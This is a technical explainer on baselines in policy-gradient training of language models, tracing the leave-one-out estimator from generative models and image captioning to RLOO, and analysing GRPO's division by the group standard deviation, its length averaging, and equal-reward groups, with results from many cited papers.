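$$\text{Var}(r_i - b_i) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\sigma^2$$

The variance of the advantage is twice that of the rewards with two samples, 1.25 times with five and 1.07 times with 16. The greedy response avoids this noise, but its reward can be far from the average. To compare the two, suppose the policy's responses earn 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same proportions as in the running example. The average reward is 1 and the variance is 0.5. If rewards are unrelated to the gradients of the responses, the noise in the gradient estimate is proportional to the average squared advantage.

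| Baseline | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.50 |
| One other sample ($K = 2$) | 1.00 |
| Greedy response, 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Three other samples ($K = 4$) | 0.67 |
| Four other samples ($K = 5$) | 0.63 |
| True average, 1 | 0.50 |

In general, the leave-one-out baseline is better than the greedy one when the greedy reward differs from the average reward by more than $\sigma/\sqrt{K-1}$, the typical error of a mean of $K-1$ samples. With $K = 2$, this threshold is $\sigma$, one standard deviation of the reward.

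### From generative models to route planning

Mnih and Rezende (2016) used the independence argument for a different problem in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, where they trained generative models with discrete hidden variables. Their objective was the logarithm of an average over $K$ samples, so the basic gradient estimate multiplied every sample's gradient by the same number, giving good and bad samples in the same set equal credit.

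They therefore gave each sample its own baseline. To compute it, they replaced the sample's term in the objective with the average of the other samples' terms. They then subtracted this baseline from the actual objective. The baseline doesn't depend on the sample itself, so the estimate stays unbiased, and the extra computation is negligible. If we drop the logarithm and use rewards as the terms, the difference becomes $(r_i - b_i)/K$, where $b_i$ is the average reward of the other samples. This is the weight in the leave-one-out estimator.

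*Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) used the name "leave-one-out" for a baseline of this kind in a sequence model. When rewards come at every step, two samples may contain different numbers of tokens at the same step, so their remaining rewards aren't comparable. The paper therefore matched samples by the number of tokens written. This problem doesn't arise when there is a single reward at the end of the response.

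Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied the idea to ordinary expected reward. They trained a network to solve the travelling salesman problem for 20 cities. The network output each tour as a sequence, and training minimized the expected tour length. They argued that drawing one sample per problem wastes data. The network encodes each problem only once, however many tours it samples, and the additional tours supply the baseline. They needed less data to reach the same performance when they drew several samples per problem.

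A longer paper by the same group, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), gives a one-line proof of the leave-one-out estimator, which it describes as adapted from Mnih and Rezende. It also compares baselines on a generative model with $10^{20}$ possible hidden states, using four samples. The logarithm of the gradient variance was 13.81 without a baseline, 8.48 with extra samples drawn only to serve as baselines, and 7.06 when the four samples served as baselines for one another.

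Kool and colleagues were developing a more elaborate method that never draws the same sample twice and corrects for the resulting dependence between samples. On a model with only 100 hidden states, where duplicates are common, it lowered the log-variance from 6.65 to 6.29. On the large model, it made almost no difference. Long text responses are similar to the large model in that exact duplicates are rare. Kool and colleagues called the plain leave-one-out version "simple yet strong" and knew of no recent work on such estimators that had compared against it.

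### Luo's captioning experiments

Luo also credits the baseline to Mnih and Rezende. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* presents it as a form of self-critical training because the baseline still comes from the captioning model's own outputs, though it uses the other samples instead of the greedy caption.

The experiments compared the two baselines on COCO, again with CIDEr as the reward after cross-entropy training. Both methods sampled five captions per image, so the greedy version learned from the same number of captions but needed one more decoding for its baseline. The first two networks in the table are the simple network and an attention network from Rennie and colleagues. The scores are for beam search.

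| Network | CIDEr, greedy baseline | CIDEr, leave-one-out baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 | 0.8 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 | 2.1 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 | 1.2 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 | 3.0 |

For a more reliable estimate, Luo trained five UpDown networks with cross-entropy, then continued training each one with both methods, using larger batches and longer training. The average score was 127.3 with the greedy baseline and 127.9 with the leave-one-out baseline, which scored higher in all five pairs, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. This makes the improvement credible but small, about the same as the 0.6 points that Rennie and colleagues had gained over a learned baseline. The gain is half what UpDown showed in the shorter run, which makes sense if the benefit comes from lower noise, because larger batches also reduce noise. The Transformer's gain of 3 points is larger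 but comes from only one comparison.

Luo measured the variance of the gradient after each epoch, and it was always lower with the leave-one-out baseline. Another test used one separately sampled caption as the baseline instead of the greedy caption, and CIDEr on UpDown fell from 122.7 to 122.1. The greedy caption therefore gave better results than one other sample but worse results than four, which matches the order in the table of squared advantages. The drop of 0.6 is no larger than the spread between seeds in the five-network test, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

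### RLOO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used the estimator from Kool and colleagues' 2019 paper to train language models on human preferences. They cite neither Rennie and colleagues nor Luo. The captioning method and RLOO are the same estimator, but they appear to have reached their fields separately, with Mnih and Rezende's paper as the common source.

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that language model training doesn't need PPO's critic and small steps, which are meant for policies that start from random weights and produce very noisy gradients. After pretraining and supervised training, a language model has far fewer plausible choices. In their measurements on a Llama model, the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 tokens had more than 90%. Ranzato and colleagues had made a similar point when they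 started MIXER from a model trained with cross-entropy.

RLOO samples $K$ responses per prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward-model score, and applies the leave-one-out formula to the results. It needs no critic. Ahmadian and colleagues tested it on two public datasets. The task in TL;DR is to summarize Reddit posts, and Anthropic-HH consists of conversations with an assistant that should be helpful and harmless. They trained Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Llama-7B on Anthropic-HH. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the reference summaries for TL;DR and with the responses people had preferred for Anthropic-HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

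| Method | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $K = 4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, $K = 2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, $K = 4$ | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RAFT also samples $K$ responses, but it trains with cross-entropy on the best one and discards the rest. RLOO learns from the worse responses too, and with two samples it scored higher on TL;DR than RAFT did with four. Because RAFT trains on a single response, it also depends heavily on which response the reward model scores highest. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's training degraded much more than RLOO's.

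RLOO's lead over DPO (direct preference optimization), which generates no responses during training, held up in a later test with 23 languages. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), models trained with RLOO on data in all 23 languages won 47% of direct comparisons with DPO models and lost 41%, averaged over the languages. The exception was a pair of models trained only on English data, in which the RLOO model won 37.5% of the English comparisons and lost 46.5%.

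RLOO's lead in the table with $K = 4$ may come partly from having more data, since it generated four responses per prompt while PPO and plain REINFORCE generated one. The table is also weak evidence about the best $K$. Averaged over the three columns, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with two samples and 61.9% with four, and for Pythia on the conversation data, two samples did better than four. The test sets had 1,000 prompts, which alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.5 points.

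### Was PPO tuned well enough?

PPO's scores are suspiciously low. On the conversations with Llama, where it won only 32%, its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 chose the more helpful reply, and it will seldom choose a single short sentence. This looks like a failed training run, which many of PPO's settings can cause. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. Their results show that RLOO works with little tuning, but not how it compares with PPO at its best.

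Later comparisons found a much smaller difference. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) introduced an open-source version of RLOO, built on a PPO implementation that followed *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study of the small choices that affect PPO's performance. With $K = 2$ and Pythia-6.9B, RLOO won 78.7% of comparisons with the reference summaries on TL;DR. This was 4.5 points more than Ahmadian and colleagues had reported for two samples, so differences in starting models and code can matter more than using four samples instead of two. Hugging Face described RLOO's win rate as competitive with PPO's and stressed that RLOO was more efficient. It used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran twice as fast with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

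*MA-RLHF* (2024) reached a similar result with Gemma-2B, another small language model. PPO and RLOO started from the same policy and used the same reward model, and RLOO with four samples performed about as well as PPO on TL;DR. Neither test reproduced the ten-point lead from *Back to Basics*, but RLOO matched PPO on summarization without needing a critic.

For reasoning and longer tasks, whether PPO's critic or GRPO's group baseline works better depends on the batch size. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same loss except for how they computed advantages. They also varied how much PPO relied on its critic. PPO can replace part of the observed final reward with the critic's prediction from a later token, which reduces noise but introduces bias from the critic's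 errors. Larger batches also average out noise, but they don't remove this bias.

On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO generally led when batches were small. The group baseline overtook the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic once batches reached 1,024 responses, and it tied with the version that relied least on its critic at batches of 256 or more. On tasks in a computer terminal with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, the methods tied only at 2,048 responses, the largest batch tested, and those results come from one training run per setting. Wei and colleagues also gave their critics information that the policy did not receive, such as the reference answer and a worked solution to each mathematics problem, so a critic without that information might do worse.

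*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) relies on the same advantage. Its critic can take a reference answer or a grading rubric as input, and the method matched or exceeded a group-based baseline while using only one response per prompt. Critics are therefore still useful when generating responses takes a lot of computation. When a large batch is feasible, the group baseline does about as well and takes less computation.

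### The gradient as an average over pairs

With $K = 2$, each response is the other's baseline, and the leave-one-out estimate is half the difference in rewards times the difference between the two log-probability gradients. Ahmadian and colleagues noted its similarity to methods that raise the probability of a preferred response and lower that of a rejected one. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that the estimate for any $K$ is the average of this expression over all pairs in the group:

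$$\hat{g} = \binom{K}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)$$

The four responses of the running example form six pairs. The pair with rewards 2 and 0 gets a weight of 1, the pair with equal rewards gets 0, and the other four get 1/2 each. The best response wins all three of its pairs. Each mediocre response loses to the best one and beats the worst one, and the two effects on its probability cancel.

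Statisticians call an average of a symmetric function over all pairs, or over all subsets of some other fixed size, a U-statistic, and a theory from 1948 describes its error. It splits the gradient estimate into three uncorrelated parts. They are the true gradient, the error that would remain with a perfect critic, and a remainder that comes from estimating the average reward. A perfect critic here is one that knows the policy's exact expected reward for the prompt. If $V$ is the variance of a single response's gradient estimate with such a critic, the mean squared error for one prompt is

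$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g} - \nabla J\|^2 = \frac{V}{K} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{K^2}\right)$$

The remainder shrinks faster than the main term, so a large group does almost as well as a perfect critic. When rewards are unrelated to the gradients, their sum is exactly $V/(K-1)$, so a group of $K$ responses is as accurate as $K-1$ responses with a perfect critic. The error is then 33% above the perfect critic's with four responses, 14% with eight and 1.6% with 64.

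The gap can be much larger in special cases. In the earlier example with one weight, one right answer and one wrong answer, the policy answers correctly 60% of the time. The variance is 0.0120 with groups of four, 0.0024 with a perfect critic and 0.0096 with no baseline. The remainder is unusually large here because the reward completely determines the gradient.

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap for language models with half a billion parameters on 500 arithmetic questions. At every group size from 4 to 64, the error was largest without a baseline. With eight responses, the group baseline's error was close to the perfect critic's, and with 32 or more the two were nearly indistinguishable. These results fit the favorable calculation much better than the one-weight example.

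Zhou and colleagues also prove that no baseline computed from the prompt alone does better in the limit of large groups, provided that the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the gradient. The result does not cover PPO's critic, because that critic makes a new prediction after every token. It could in principle beat even the perfect critic of this analysis, so the result is consistent with PPO's lead at small batch sizes.

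### Choosing the group size

Larger groups give better baselines, but at a fixed cost they leave room for fewer prompts. Suppose a training step can afford $N$ responses, divided among $N/K$ prompts. Zhou and colleagues' bound on the error of the trained policy then depends on $K$ through

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 K + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{K}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain with a perfect critic, and $c_3$ reflects the error in the baseline. The sum is smallest at $K^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. If the gradient differs greatly between prompts, it is better to sample more prompts and keep the groups small. Neither the budget $N$ nor the number of training steps appears in the formula for $K^*$, so the best group size for a given model and dataset should stay the same when the budget grows.

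Zhou and colleagues tested this prediction on two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,024 responses per step and repeated each setting five times. Groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. On the harder MATH dataset, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. The best group size was 64 with 1,024 or 2,048 responses per step and 128 with 4,096, although the theory predicts no change. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited number of training prompts explains the shift. It could also be chance, since each setting was run only once and all the accuracies lie between 75% and 78%.

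The formula suggests that such differences should be hard to detect. An optimum of 32 means that $c_3$ is about 1,000 times $c_1$. If $c_2$ is as large as $c_3$, which is roughly the case when rewards are unrelated to gradients, then groups of 16 or 64 raise the total by only 1.5%, while groups of four raise it by 18%. Very small groups are therefore a disadvantage, but sizes from 16 to 64 should work about equally well. Wei and colleagues likewise found that, for batches of 4,096 responses, groups of 16 were at or near the size that brought the estimated gradient closest to the true one.

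Hard problems with right-or-wrong rewards are another reason to avoid small groups. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. When the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, this happens to 66% of groups of four, 19% of groups of 16 and 0.1% of groups of 64. DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, sampled 64 responses per question.

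## Group-relative policy optimization and its normalizations

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces PPO's critic with the average reward of a group of responses, and it adds two divisions that the leave-one-out estimator lacks. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to train a mathematics model at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which later used it to train its reasoning model R1. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) remarks that GRPO became the default in many open-source projects, often without a stated reason.

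### The algorithm

GRPO handles each batch of prompts as follows:

1. The policy samples $K$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_K$, to each prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from $r_i$ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $s$. All tokens of the response share the resulting advantage $A_i$.
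4. The algorithm takes one or more gradient steps on these responses and then samples new ones.

In symbols, the advantage and the objective that the gradient steps increase are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big( \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t} \Big)\right]$$

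Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of a token. $D_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model at that token. It is defined as $D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. $D_{i,t}$ is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

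| Part of GRPO | Counterpart in earlier methods |
|---|---|
| Group mean as the baseline | The leave-one-out baseline, up to the factor $(K-1)/K$ |
| Importance ratio and clipping | The same in PPO |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | None in PPO or RLOO |
| Average over the tokens of each response | None in PPO's formula, but common in PPO code |
| KL term in the loss | PPO and RLOO subtract the KL penalty from the reward |

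The fourth row comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which checked five open-source implementations of PPO for language models. All five averaged the loss over the length of the response, contrary to PPO's formula, so the practice is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect it came from pretraining code, where every text fills a window of fixed length, so the average divides by a constant.

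Shao and colleagues present GRPO as a variant of PPO. They dropped the critic to save memory and computation, and because it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. They cite Schulman and colleagues for PPO, Ouyang and colleagues for the usual KL penalty, and a blog post by Schulman for their estimate of it. They do not cite Williams's REINFORCE paper or any of the earlier work on self-baselines, including SCST, ReMax and the travelling-salesman paper by Kool and colleagues. *Back to Basics*, which brought the leave-one-out baseline to language models, appeared in the same month as the GRPO paper. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) later derived the core of GRPO from REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline.

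### The DeepSeekMath run

Shao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions and trained it further on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. A program can check the answers to these questions, but the reward came from a learned reward model. The policy sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each question, and the KL coefficient was 0.04.

Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test of elementary school mathematics, although none of the training questions came from it.

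The policy made only one update on each batch of samples. Every importance ratio was then exactly 1 and clipping had no effect, and in their appendix Shao and colleagues drop both to simplify the gradient for this case:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \big(A_i + \beta\,(u_{i,t} - 1)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\right]$$

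This is REINFORCE with a normalized group baseline, an average over length and a KL term. The parts that GRPO takes from PPO had no effect in the run that introduced GRPO. Apart from the KL term and a constant factor of 63/64, the estimator in that run differs from the one Luo had used for captions only in dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by response length.

The paper doesn't test either division separately. In its closest comparison, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than a method that samples from the current policy and trains only on the correct responses. But GRPO also took its rewards from a reward model instead of an answer check, and it lowered the probability of poor responses. Any of these differences could explain the result.

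### Dividing by the standard deviation

The four responses of the running example have a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Rewards of 200, 100, 0 and 100 would give the same advantages, and so would 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the learning rate independent of the reward's units, but it also gives a group with nearly equal rewards as strong an update as a group with large differences. If the rewards come from a learned reward model, small differences may be mostly error.

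With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation depends only on how many responses in the group are correct. If $k$ of $K$ responses are correct, it equals $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. In a group of eight, responses get the following advantages.

| Correct responses | Without division: correct | Without division: wrong | With division: correct | With division: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
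| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the effect as a formula that is loudest about prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the single odd response in a lopsided group, whose advantage is 2.65, but not of the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that a prompt's update is exactly

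$$s\,(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-})$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ is the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses and $\bar g_{-}$ that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor is $s^2$. For equally large differences between the gradients, an evenly split group of eight therefore moves the policy 1.5 times as far as a group with one correct response, compared with 2.3 times without the division. The evenly split group still counts most, by a smaller margin.

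The division also changes what the training maximizes. In a very large group, the mean reward is the policy's success rate $p$ on the prompt and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting $p$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the expected value of $r \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is $\nabla p$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, \big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

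In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derived this and the corresponding functions for related methods. REINFORCE maximizes the average success rate over all prompts, and GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of $2 \arcsin \sqrt p$. The last three columns of the table give the derivative of each function, which is the weight the method gives to a small gain in the success rate.

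| Method | Function of $p$ | Weight at 1% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2 \arcsin \sqrt p$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Training on correct responses only | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Dividing by the variance | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |

Under GRPO, raising the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias.

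The extra weight on hard prompts is much smaller at realistic group sizes. When the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response and have no effect. For groups of this size, Bay and Yearick's finite-group formula implies a weight of 2.6 at a success rate of 1% and 1.9 at 50%, so the hard prompt gets only 1.4 times the weight of the medium one. With groups of 64, as in DeepSeekMath, the weights are 6.7 and 2.0.

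Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on each. They treated each prompt as a separate policy with a single weight. In the limit of large groups, problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time accounted for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

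Group size therefore slightly changes GRPO's objective as well as its noise, but the change in the objective is hard to see in practice. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) found that the average reward curve was nearly the same for both group sizes tested in training runs with three language models.

REINFORCE++ (Hu, 2025) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which makes the learning rate independent of the reward's units without favoring easy and hard prompts. Every prompt in a training step has the same divisor, so the prompts' relative weights don't change. Liu and colleagues point out that batch-wide scaling is standard in reinforcement learning and that GRPO's division within each prompt is the exception.

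### Averaging over the length of the response

REINFORCE multiplies every token's gradient by the full advantage, while GRPO first divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct, so the baseline is 0.5, and responses of either kind can have 200 or 1,000 tokens. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each token gets the following weight.

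| Response | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.5 | −0.0025 |

A short wrong response loses probability five times as fast per token as a long one. Dividing by response length therefore favors long responses among wrong ones and short responses among correct ones.

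Length averaging also breaks the proof that a baseline has no effect on the expected gradient. The baseline now enters as $b/|y|$, which depends on the sampled response:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{b}{|y|}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\right]$$

This is generally not zero, so the choice of baseline influences how long the responses become. With a baseline of 0, only correct responses contribute to the gradient and length averaging favors short ones, while with a baseline of 1, only wrong responses contribute and it favors long ones. The group mean lies in between and makes the advantages of a group add up to zero, so the two pressures would cancel if length were unrelated to correctness. Length averaging makes responses longer overall only if the policy reacts more strongly to the pressure on wrong responses.

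Liu and colleagues proposed that this bias partly explains why the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, grew steadily longer during training. Many people took this growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested their idea with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant, such as the maximum length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions with both methods. Responses grew longer under both while the reward was rising, but after it leveled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO.

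Their measurements of R1-Zero itself give less support to the explanation. On 500 MATH questions, the pretrained model's correct answers averaged 621 characters and its wrong ones 1,039. After training, the averages were 4,965 and 8,206. Both had grown about eightfold, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. This doesn't rule out the bias, because whether an answer will be wrong isn't known while it is being generated, and a learned habit of writing more would lengthen both kinds. But wrong answers were already longer before this training, so their greater length alone isn't evidence of a flaw in the loss. As Liu and colleagues note, hard questions lead to long answers and to more mistakes.

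DAPO, a 2025 training recipe by Yu and colleagues, changes the average in another way. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses, while DAPO adds up the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. For the four responses in the table, DAPO would divide every token's term by 2,400, so long and short wrong responses would get the same weight per token. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares the two formulas and reports that when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO's average, its wrong responses became considerably longer than its correct ones.

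### Groups with equal rewards

A group with equal rewards has no effect on the update. (In practice, code adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) For right-or-wrong rewards, the probability of such a group is

$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

which is 43% for groups of eight when the policy solves the problem 10% of the time. On Big-Math, the average over all problems was 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none, and for these no group size tested would help. The share of such groups also grows during training as the policy masters more of its prompts.

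Groups with equal rewards don't distort the undivided gradient, since the proof for the leave-one-out baseline already covers them, but they waste computation and shrink the effective batch. DAPO therefore samples extra prompts, discards these groups and fills the batch with the rest. The discarded groups would have added nothing to the sum, so removing them doesn't change the expected direction of the update, and the gain comes from the groups that replace them.

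The extra groups take a lot of compute. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 steps with each method, using groups of eight. DAPO averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.9% for GRPO, but it took 905 GPU hours instead of 528. The two methods also differ in how they average and clip the loss, so the filter may not account for the whole gain.

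Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid the extra computation by filtering questions before the policy generates any answers. A small text-classification network learns to predict the policy's success rate from the wording of the question, and keeps learning as the policy changes. After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, the policy trains only on questions with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%. This raised the average to 39.4% in 530 GPU hours. Adding DAPO's other changes raised it to 40.3% in the same time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the improvement over GRPO was 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training questions.

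This filter removes the prompts that GRPO's division emphasizes, and accuracy still rises. With groups of eight, sampling prompts with mixed results seems more useful than giving extra weight to the rare success on a very hard prompt.

Bay and Yearick mention another proposal, which is to compare each reward with a constant so that a group whose rewards are all equal still produces an update. Experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest that this can do harm. They trained two models on mathematics problems, sampling four responses per prompt and giving correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

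| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| The same, without equal-reward groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| RAFT with importance ratios and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |

Xiong and colleagues found that plain REINFORCE matched GRPO once they discarded groups whose responses all received the same reward. Training on groups in which every response was wrong was the main source of harm, and normalizing by the group's mean and standard deviation otherwise made little difference. They conclude that GRPO succeeds because it implicitly filters out same-reward groups.

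The filter, however, results from subtracting the baseline. In an all-wrong group, REINFORCE without a baseline lowers the probability of all four responses, although nothing in the group indicates what would be better. Subtracting the group mean changes their weights from −1 to 0. The experiment therefore shows where the group baseline matters most, but gives no reason to think that dividing by the standard deviation contributed.

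### Tests of the corrections

Liu and colleagues show in their appendix that Dr. GRPO's advantages equal those of RLOO up to a constant factor. Dr. GRPO's corrections therefore turn GRPO into RLOO, the earlier estimator from captioning, with PPO's ratio and clipping added. These additions have no effect when there is one update per batch.

The most direct evidence that Dr. GRPO helps is that it shortened wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They also used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 43.3% of AIME 2024 problems, a record for that size at the time. But the training also depended on their choice of prompt format and questions, and AIME has only 30 problems, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the two divisions.

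*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalizations one at a time. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps, with two random seeds per variant and one run of standard GRPO. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. Dr. GRPO was the only variant to beat the standard run with both seeds, but its average lead was smaller than the gap between its two seeds. An earlier study, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), compared training on only correct responses with training on only wrong ones. It found the same pattern of results after removing the length bias.

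*GPG*, by Chu, Huang and colleagues (2026), simplifies GRPO further. It removes the reference model, the KL term and PPO's clipped loss, and it corrects biases in the advantage and the gradient. Chu and colleagues report that GPG consistently outperforms GRPO on text-only and multimodal tasks while using less computation. This is good evidence that the removed parts are unnecessary, but GPG makes so many changes at once that the comparison doesn't show which of them improved the results.

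Such comparisons also have to control for the size of the updates. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), dropping the division by the standard deviation can shrink the advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Dropping the length divisor without replacing it with a constant makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels most of a constant factor. But the rescaling still changes the weight of the loss relative to a separate KL term, and this alone may make a variant look better or worse.

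### For and against the division

Few people defend the length average, but the division by the standard deviation is harder to judge. Its main appeal is that it emphasizes hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which had 6,000 prompts with one weight each and groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Some of this lead may come from larger steps, since the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. DAPO's filter was faster than either method but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Prompts in the simulation also don't affect each other, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all of them.

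Extra weight on hard prompts makes updates noisier. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one response in a group is correct, that response supplies all the information about what to reinforce. In a group of 64, its advantage is 7.9. If it reached the right answer by a lucky guess, the update reinforces that guess with nearly eight times the weight that a correct response gets in an evenly split group.

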